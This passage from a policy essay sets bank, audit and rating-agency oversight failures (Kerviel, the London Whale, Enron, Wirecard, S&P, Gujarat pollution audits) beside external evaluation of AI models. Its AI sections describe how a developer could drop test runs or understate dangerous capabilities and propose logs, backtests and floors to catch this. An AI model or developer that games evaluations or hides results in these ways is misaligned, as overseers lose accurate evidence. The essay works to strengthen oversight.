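Even so, control teams kept noticing anomalies in his trades. The inspectors counted 74 email exchanges in which a team raised one between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 of the exchanges directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10.

| Who raised the alert | Number | What usually happened |
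|---|---|---|
| Market risk team | 25 | Blamed recording errors, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Staff comparing trading records with the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations, even improbable ones; managers did not react when told |
| Staff chasing trades with missing details | 10 | Followed procedure without checking whether his answers were true |
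| Accounting review team | 7 | Checked only that internal figures explained the balances |
| Other teams | 19 | Mostly accepted an explanation or correction; one alert led to his exposure |

The staff had rarely broken the rules. Their procedures required them to clear discrepancies, and cancelling the trade was enough to clear one. They mostly did not have to check whether the trade had been real, or tell a superior when the sums were enormous. Kerviel supported his answers with seven forged emails, and he varied the fake trades so that he seldom dealt with the same people twice.

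If each of the 38 directly linked alerts before the final one had an independent 10% chance of prompting a proper investigation, there was only about a 2% chance that none of them would (0.9³⁸). Either each alert's chance was much lower than 10% or, more plausibly, the failures shared a cause. Team after team accepted answers from Kerviel or from the assistant who handled his trades. The assistant belonged to the independent operations division but entered almost 15% of the fake trades. The inspectors suspected collusion and left that question to the courts.

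Kerviel's direct supervisor left in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him for two and a half months. During that time Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading book. That November the futures exchange Eurex sent two letters of inquiry about his trading. In one question, Eurex mentioned purchases of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. Compliance staff passed Kerviel's explanation to his new manager, who did not react.

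The alert that finally exposed Kerviel began like the others. On 7 January 2008, a risk calculation showed a huge exposure to one trading partner, caused by eight fake trades. Kerviel gave an explanation that the employee handling the matter later admitted she had not understood. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk team closed the case the next day.

But on 8 January the accounting division had received a copy of the data used to calculate how much capital the bank needed, and Kerviel's cancellation of the eight trades did not change that copy. On 15 January the accountants found that the trades added about €3 billion to the assets on which the requirement depended. They kept asking questions, and Kerviel named a different trading partner and forged a confirmation. A manager then suggested telephoning that firm, and the call, on Saturday 19 January, revealed that the trade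 did not exist.

### Applying the remedy to AI

An outside evaluator of AI models needs something like the accountants' copy of 8 January. If a developer runs the tests and forwards the scores, it can leave out a run as easily as Leeson left out account 88888. The developer could instead send a full record of every run straight to storage that only the evaluator controls. Including a digital fingerprint of the model would let others check whether the developer later released the same one. Someone must also read these records and act on them. Baring Securities received margin data every day and did not act on it.

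Someone must also be required to act on the findings. If a framework only sends a worrying result to executives for consideration, they can accept a plausible explanation and take no action. A stronger rule would name who must respond and by when, and would block the release in the meantime. Only someone outside the team that built the model could lift the block, and only after confirming the team's explanation with independent evidence. A better score on a second test would not be enough, just as a cancelled trade should not have been enough at Société Générale. One person should also see all the alerts about a model, because a series of small oddities is stronger evidence of a problem than any one of them.

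Reconciliation, the strongest of the bank controls, mostly does not work for AI evaluations. Every genuine futures contract has another party with its own record, and the two records should agree exactly, so a difference of even one contract means something is wrong. A capability score has no second party with a matching record. Another evaluator can repeat the test, but if scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier example, two honest testers who each run it once will differ by more than 5 points about 38% of the time. They may also agree and both be wrong, if neither worked hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

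Leeson's losses also led to demands for cash, whatever his books showed. A developer that underestimates a model's dangerous ability faces no such demand before release, and may learn of its mistake only when someone misuses the model. Other companies do hold some records of AI development. A cloud provider's invoices, for example, can confirm how much computing power a developer rented to train a model, but not what the model can do.

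## Bank capital rules: the bank's own risk model sets its limit

Barings misjudged its risk because one man both traded and kept the records. Even with complete records, a bank can report too little risk if its model is lenient. Since the late 1990s, supervisors have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. It comes mainly from shareholders and is costly to raise, so a bank saves money when its model produces a lower capital requirement.

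### Value-at-risk

The standard measure of trading risk has been value-at-risk, or VaR, a forecast of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If the one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $10 million, the portfolio should lose more than $10 million on only about one trading day in 100. VaR does not measure how much more it could lose on that day.

Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4 million. On 1% of days the loss will be more than 2.33 standard deviations, so the VaR is $9.3 million. The hard part is estimating the standard deviation. Banks typically use one to three years of past prices, according to *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017), and their staff choose the period. A calm period gives a low VaR. The staff also choose how much weight to give recent days and how closely to assume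 different assets move together.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, adopted rules that required a bank to scale its VaR to a ten-day period and hold at least three times the result as capital. For the portfolio above, the minimum is about $88 million. If the bank's analysts put the standard deviation at $3.2 million instead of $4 million, the minimum falls to about $71 million. Later standards base the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but supervisors still use VaR to check whether a bank's model is accurate.

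### The London Whale

In January 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase changed its VaR model while it was over its risk limit. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in a March 2013 report. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its surplus deposits, and a team in London traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The positions were so large that other traders called one member of the team the London Whale.

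That month the office's VaR rose above its own limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The chief executive and the chief risk officer raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. By then the office had a new model, and its VaR fell from about $132 million to $66 million, although the trades were no safer.

An analyst on the trading side of the office built the model. The bank's Model Review Group, which was outside the office, checked and approved it while the office pressed for a quick answer. The reviewers knew staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand, and they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate this, which it never did. The Senate investigators concluded that the bank should also have got approval from its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The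 bank had told the supervisor about the breach and the coming model, and the supervisor did not question the change.

JPMorgan's own inquiry later found an error in the spreadsheets. The formula for measuring how far a rate had moved should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula halved every movement. A move from 100 to 110, for example, would come out as 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

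The office was now $29 million under its own limit instead of $37 million over it, and the traders kept buying and selling. The portfolio grew from $51 billion in face value at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Around that time, a different measure put the portfolio's potential loss over a year at $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer dismissed it as "garbage". By the end of 2012 the portfolio had lost about $6.2 billion.

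In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The old model would have kept the office over its limit, and the bank's executives would have had to decide openly whether to raise the limit again. It would not have forecast the eventual loss either, because a one-day VaR is not an upper bound on losses that build up over months.

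JPMorgan had set this limit for itself and could change it, so it held all four jobs. Under the capital rules, the bank does only the measuring, while supervisors write the trigger rule, enforce it, and can check the bank's measurement.

### Counting the bad days

The check is called backtesting. The American rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a bank to count, once a quarter, the days in the past 250 on which its trading loss exceeded its VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce about 2.5 of these exceptions, and the count determines the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement.

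The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) divides the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, and normally nothing happens. Five to nine is yellow, where the model may or may not be at fault and the bank has to explain itself. Ten or more is red, where the model is almost certainly wrong. (The current text calls the middle zone amber.)

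The Committee published the probabilities behind these boundaries. A bank whose model covers only 97% of days instead of 99% would average 7.5 exceptions a year. If its results follow a bell curve, it sets its VaR at 1.88 standard deviations instead of 2.33 and so understates its risk by 19%. Based on the published table, it has a 12.8% chance of landing in the green zone (four or fewer exceptions), a 65.1% chance of yellow (five to nine) and a 22.1% chance of red (ten or more).

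| Days the model really covers | Understatement of risk | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee chose graduated penalties because a single pass mark would work badly. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate ones. If they set the threshold at seven, they would reject only 1.4% of accurate models, but they would accept a model with 97% coverage 37.5% of the time.

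The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets the multiplier at 1.50 in the green zone, raises it from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine, and caps it at 2.00. Suppose an honest bank measures its risk at $100 million and holds $150 million of capital. A bank with the same trades that uses the 97% model measures its risk at $81 million and holds about $121 million. If it then has seven exceptions, its multiplier rises to 1.83 and it must hold $148 million.

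So the penalty roughly cancels the discount, as the Committee intended when it set the increases to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard. This is a weak deterrent. With exceptions on 3% of days, the bank will take about 167 trading days, or eight months, to reach its fifth exception, and its requirement stays lower in the meantime. The supervisor can also withdraw permission to use the model, which is a stronger threat.

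The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* closes some loopholes. Profits from trading during the day could hide a bad forecast, so the bank also works out what it would have gained or lost had it kept the previous evening's positions. It counts exceptions for both the actual and the hypothetical results and uses the higher number. If the day's result or the VaR figure is missing, the day counts as an exception. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must use the supervisors' standard formula.

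The probabilities hold only if one day's result has no bearing on the next. But exceptions cluster, because markets stay turbulent for weeks, and an honest bank can land in the yellow or red zone during a crisis. When this happened in the spring of 2020, British supervisors let banks offset the extra capital, and the EU changed its law so that banks could leave some exceptions out of the count. That was probably sensible, but the exception count then constrained banks least when markets were at their worst.

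### When capital is short

The Whale case could have been the result of one badly run office. To look for a wider pattern, Begley and colleagues studied 497 quarterly reports of VaR and exceptions from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in 100. If exceptions become more common when a bank is short of capital, it has probably been reporting too little risk.

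Exceptions were more common when banks had less equity. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, against an average of 0.54. This estimate is relative to the bank's own average and adjusts for what was happening to all banks in that quarter. The link was strongest in a crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions.

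Some banks may have had poor models that failed in the financial crisis just as their capital was shrinking. To distinguish this from deliberate under-reporting, the researchers compared banks on either side of the boundary between green and yellow. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green if it is careful. A bank with four to eight expects to be yellow and face extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks just below the boundary had 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, and banks just above it had 2.48.

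This is suggestive, though only 24 observations were on the yellow side. A bank with more past exceptions is also more likely to have a bad model, but model quality should decline gradually as the count rises. There is no obvious reason for it to drop sharply exactly where the penalties begin.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation below that of a truthful bank understated its VaR by about 20%. That is close to the understatement from the 97% model in the table, which backtesting usually catches eventually. The average capital charge for trading in the sample was $1.67 billion in 2008, so a 20% reduction would be worth about $330 million.

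Banks may be able to understate their risk without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks build their VaR models, including the simulation method and the length of price history. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. A supervisor could approve each of those choices and still end up with a risk figure that is too low.

Loans are a harder test because defaults take longer to appear than trading losses. From 2007 German banks could use their own models to set capital for loans, and they moved their portfolios to the new system in stages, so researchers could compare loans under the banks' models with loans still under the standard rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that banks systematically under-reported risk, especially where they had more to gain. Large banks benefited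 at the expense of smaller ones.

In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted. A bank that forecast 15 defaults among 1,000 loans, for example, would have had 20 to 25. Loans made under the model-based rules also defaulted more often, yet carried lower capital requirements. Banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the regulatory model implied. The interest rate is a second estimate of the same risk, made by people who would lose money if they set it too low.

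### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on the output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (its assets scaled by how risky they are) with its own models and again with the supervisors' standard formula. The figure it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard one. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

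Suppose the standard formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion. At an 8% capital requirement, the bank would hold $8 billion under the formula and $4.8 billion under its models. The floor raises the bank's figure to $72.5 billion and its required capital to $5.8 billion.

A more lenient model saves a bank no capital once its total falls below the floor, but the bank still has an incentive to understate its risk above that level. For example, a bank that would honestly report $85 billion could adjust its models to report $72.5 billion and save $1 billion of capital. The floor applies to the bank's total, so a low estimate for one portfolio can reduce the capital it needs as long as the total stays above the floor. Because the standard formula is crude, the floor may also require a bank with unusually safe loans to hold capital as if they were riskier, which weakens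 its reason to hold safe loans.

### Who checks the model

Banks also have people who check models before anyone relies on them. In guidance issued in April 2011, known as SR 11-7, American supervisors said that people who neither built nor used a model should validate it, and that these validators should have the competence and standing to get it changed. JPMorgan adopted its new VaR model nine months later. The bank's separate review group found a real weakness in the model but lacked the standing, or the will, to refuse approval.

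On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with a version that banks can adapt to their size and the models they use. The Federal Reserve issued it with the two other federal bank supervisors, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew their guidance on models for detecting money laundering, their 1997 guidance on credit scoring and an examiners' handbook, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

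The new guidance has little force. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The backtest is part of the capital regulations, which are separate and binding. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the new guidance covers other kinds of AI model but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so it has nothing on how to validate a chatbot that a bank uses to help assess loans.

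### LIBOR

Banks could influence their own profits more directly through LIBOR, the London interbank rate, which determined payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of large banks estimated what they would pay to borrow from one another. Their trade body, the British Bankers' Association, had the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates dropped and the rest averaged. With eight estimates left, a bank that moved its own by 0.04 percentage points and stayed in the middle group moved the rate by 0.005 points, worth $1.25 million on $100 billion of three-month contracts. Barclays agreed in 2012 to pay about $450 million in penalties over its estimates, and other banks later paid more. In 2014 a separate company, owned by the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange, took over the administration, but the banks still supplied the estimates,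 so it could police them but not replace them. The more lasting remedy was to replace LIBOR, in stages up to 2024, mostly with rates calculated from actual transactions.

### Forecasts without outcomes

A bank makes about 250 value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts a year and learns within a day whether its losses exceeded each one, whereas an AI developer that judges a model safe to release makes one forecast and may never learn whether it was right.

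Suppose developers believe that each release has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and the true chance is one in 100. There is still a 90% chance that ten releases pass without a catastrophe, compared with 99% if the developers were right. Ten releases without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence of which figure is correct. Proposed limits on AI progress that depend on capability scores have the same weakness, because a score that is too low produces no visible exception.

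Developers could backtest some of their more ordinary forecasts. Before releasing an AI agent, a company could state that it will exceed its instructions in no more than one session in 10,000. An outsider with access to the logs could then examine a million sessions chosen at random and check whether more than about 100 contained a breach. Safeguards would tighten as the count rose, and a missing log would count as a breach, as a missing figure does for a bank. But the outsider would need a definition of a breach, which would be much more open to dispute than whether a trading desk lost $12 million on a given day.

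The output floor is easier to copy because it does not depend on outcomes. Regulators could require certain safeguards for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the developer's own tests found. Computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do, so some harmless models would have safeguards they did not need. But a developer could not avoid the safeguards by testing less thoroughly.

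## Financial audit after Enron: outside examiners paid by the company

Bank supervisors start from a risk figure that the bank produced. Investors and lenders also start from accounts that a company's managers prepared, but an outside accounting firm paid by the company has checked them first.

The managers prepare the accounts under published accounting standards. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, watches staff count the stock, asks banks to confirm balances and questions the managers' estimates. It looks for errors large enough to matter to an investor. A common rule of thumb for that threshold is about 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company with $200 million in pre-tax profit, an auditor might tolerate errors that add up to less than $10 million.

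A clean audit opinion states that the company's accounts are fair in all material respects. An auditor who disagrees with the accounts can give a qualified or adverse opinion, and one who can't get enough evidence can decline to give any. Even a clean opinion offers only "reasonable assurance" and does not cover whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

The auditor cannot rewrite the accounts, dismiss a manager or stop a payment, but other people act on its opinion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, generally rejects annual accounts that come with a qualified or adverse opinion. Stock exchanges can delist a company that fails to file acceptable accounts, and loan contracts often let a bank demand early repayment. An auditor's refusal to sign can ruin a company within days, so managers have a strong reason to keep the auditor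 on their side.

### Arthur Andersen's two incomes from Enron

Enron, a Houston energy trader, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. It had moved debts and losses off its books through partnerships and other entities, some run by its chief financial officer. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given the accounts clean opinions.

Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly checking its own work. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), which covers an inquiry by a committee of Enron's board, says Andersen was paid $5.7 million for helping with the partnerships. The committee accused Andersen of failing in its professional duties. Andersen replied that the board was reviewing itself and shifting the blame.

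In *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had told the board's audit committee in February 1999 that the company's accounting practices "push limits" and were "at the edge" of what was acceptable. The directors let the practices continue. Investors received no such warning and saw only Andersen's clean audit opinion.

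The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so the firm could have survived losing Enron. But the partner in charge, David Duncan, had built his position on that one client. Andersen had a group of experts, separate from the partners who earned the fees, to rule on difficult accounting questions, but it let the partners overrule the group. Carl Bass, one of those experts, objected to some of Enron's deals. Duncan's team overruled him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

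In October 2001 Enron cut its reported equity by $1.2 billion because it had accounted for some of its off-the-books entities incorrectly. According to the Senate subcommittee, Andersen had advocated the accounting method and later decided that it broke accounting rules. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients. Its collapse left only four accounting firms large enough to audit most big companies, which makes it harder for a regulator to threaten to close another.

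### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuation, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems. They may still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another partner after five years, though the firm can stay indefinitely. An auditor who has worked on the company's audit must wait a year before taking a senior finance job there.

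The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also moved the choice of auditor from managers to an audit committee of independent directors, which hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. This gives managers less power over the auditor, but an audit committee can still fail to prevent false accounts. Enron's did, even though its chairman was a former accounting professor.

Managers must report each year on whether the company's internal controls over its accounts work, and at larger companies the auditor tests those controls and gives a separate opinion. Such a test should reveal weaknesses like the combination of duties Barings left with one trader, before any money is missing.

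Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Until then the large firms had reviewed one another, and Deloitte had given Andersen's audit practice a passing review around the time Enron went bankrupt. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm cannot cut off its inspectors' funding. The board can fine an auditor or bar it from auditing public companies.

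### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. Its inspectors select mostly risky audits and read parts of the auditor's files. The most serious type of finding is that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Reports published in August 2026 give the rates of this finding for audits inspected in 2025, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares them with earlier years.

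| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| The four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms mostly do worse. The rate across all firms inspected in 2024 was 39%, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

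An audit can be deficient even when the company's accounts are correct. In 2024 inspectors found 18 deficient EY audits. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), after the inspections one of those companies corrected its accounts and revised its report on internal controls, and another revised only its report. Inspectors often cannot tell whether accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and not the company's own books. The deficiency rates are also a poor guide to a typical audit, because inspectors chose 17 of the 18 deficient audits because they looked risky. At most one came from the 12 audits they picked at random.

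EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, expresses skepticism in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He calculates that random variation had about a one in 14,000 chance of producing the big four's combined fall from 20% to 8%. If the recent trend had continued, the figure would have been 14% to 17%.

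Kramer suspects, though he concedes he is speculating, that the regulators may have softened the results. An audit firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report with the PCAOB, which can change it. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the findings. Both steps are private. The PCAOB dated its reports on Deloitte and KPMG 21 May but its report on EY 22 July, which could mean that EY disputed its draft. The PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether they recused themselves. A change in which audits the inspectors chose could also explain some of the fall, and the PCAOB warns against comparing years.

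Research on the earlier years is more encouraging. Some governments, including China's, long kept PCAOB inspectors away from local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared those auditors with others abroad that the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious control weaknesses, and their clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections began, presumably because they trusted them more. Countries that refuse inspectors differ in other ways, and investors' trust can be misplaced, but both results suggest that inspections helped.

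### Who controls the inspectors

Sarbanes-Oxley protected the PCAOB from the audit firms but left it under the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced most of the board's members, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, CFO Dive reported. The board has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

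Enforcement has also weakened. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and that fines halved to about $17.6 million.

The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own assessments to decide which clients and accounts to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He says the change could lead to more inspections, and he may be right that the firms know where their risks lie. But the change would also give the firms more influence over where inspectors look, so the board could publish lower deficiency rates without audits having improved. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest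 auditors must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, had no American listing and so fell outside Sarbanes-Oxley. But the EU had adopted similar reforms, including bans on certain services by auditors, requirements for audit committees and limits on how long a company could keep the same auditor, and Germany had its own audit inspectors. EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and gave it clean opinions through the 2018 accounts.

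Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion, around a quarter of its assets, in accounts that trustees in Asia managed for it. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balance for three years. EY had relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. A direct inquiry to the bank might have exposed Wirecard, just as Société Générale exposed its trader Jérôme Kerviel by telephoning the other firm in a supposed trade.

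Journalists had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years. In 2019 the German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two Financial Times reporters. That October the company's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that the money existed. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts on 18 June, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

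After the reforms, the company still paid its auditor and supplied much of the evidence. Payment does not fully explain what happened, because Wirecard also paid KPMG. KPMG was hired to test specific allegations, and it reported missing proof as a finding. The speed of Wirecard's collapse also shows how much power EY had held all along, even though it had no authority over the company.

### When Standard & Poor's changed who paid

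Credit ratings offer a cleaner test of whether who pays for an evaluation affects its result. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974, when it switched to charging issuers too.

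In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the switch as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing without researchers arranging it. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Anything that made a bond safer should have raised both ratings, so a change in the gap between them should reflect a change at one of the agencies.

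S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch but rose to match them afterwards. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category, such as from A to AA. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. The rise was limited to bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had become more generous or better at its work, its other ratings should have risen too.

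The comparison with Moody's is good evidence that issuers' money influenced S&P's ratings. It does not show that the new ratings were less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before, and the study did not compare the ratings with which bonds defaulted. An issuer that pays an agency can usually also choose it, so the study cannot separate the effect of the fee from the effect of the choice. It also covers only one switch at one agency. In Gujarat, economists later tested auditors' pay more directly by assigning payment arrangements at random.

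Charging investors does not guarantee honest ratings either. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, charges investors. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Regulators often let investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so the agency's customers wanted bonds with both high interest and a high rating. AI evaluators could have the same problem with any funder who wants a particular answer, including one who wants AI development to stop.

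### Comfort or knowledge

Michael Power, a British accounting professor, made a broader objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). According to the summary in Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023), he saw financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Power also argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. The organisation learns to produce the right documents, the auditor confirms that they exist, and the public feels reassured without learning much.

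The PCAOB's plans give this objection some support. The board intends to focus on each audit firm's overall system of quality control instead of faults in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A bad system can cause faults in hundreds of audits, so there is a case for the change. But an inspector who reads the file on one company can find that it contains no evidence for the company's reported revenue, which a review of training and governance can't reveal.

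The best reply to Power is that audits change what people do. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%, and he had officials tell some villages beforehand that an audit was certain. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what they had cost. Unexplained spending was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. But project officials in those villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which an auditor was less likely to catch.

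So an audit can deter the abuses it looks for and push people toward others. The villages did not choose or pay their auditors, and Olken used road samples to measure theft independently of the audit. Without those samples, he could not have told whether theft had fallen or only the paperwork had improved.

### AI without accounting standards

Enron had to correct its accounts because they broke accounting rules. AI evaluators have no such rules to cite. If a developer reports that a model scores 98 on a dangerous ability and an evaluator gets 103, no accepted standard specifies how hard each should have tried to draw the ability out, or how much risk is tolerable at either score.

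*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits and describes the top two as not yet achievable. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. Auditors can currently do more to check factual claims than to certify safety. They can establish whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported every run and kept the promised safeguards switched on.

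Some reformers want a PCAOB for AI auditors, but the lack of standards would also limit what it could do at first. PCAOB inspectors can call an audit deficient by comparing it with written standards for what counts as enough evidence. Inspectors of AI auditors would have to write such standards before they could do the same, and revise them as models changed.

The PCAOB's rule on disclosing criticisms would be easier to copy. The board keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. A similar rule could give an AI developer confidentiality and a deadline, but the deadline would have to be much shorter because a developer may release several models in a year.

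The audit committee would work less well for AI evaluation. It represents shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. Most people whom a dangerous model might harm own no shares in its developer, while the shareholders profit from its release. Independent directors who hired an AI evaluator would still be acting for shareholders, who gain from a favourable report.

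## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

For two years from 2009, economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat randomly selected which factories could go on choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors whom the factories neither chose nor paid were far less likely to pass a factory that exceeded pollution limits, and that these factories then polluted less. The researchers who found that Standard & Poor's raised its ratings after it began charging the companies it rated did not control which bonds the change affected.

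### Audits sold below cost

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by one of the study's funders. The High Court ordered the most polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. These audits were in addition to inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants.

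Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, usually a private firm. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and send the results to the board. Under the rules, the board had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

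But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while the economists estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors who did honest work lost money. Many auditors must have been skipping measurements and getting their numbers some other way. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. The board's review was mostly a formality. Because the board did not follow up on the audits, industry went to court to end them, but lost.

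### The lottery

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. The economists randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

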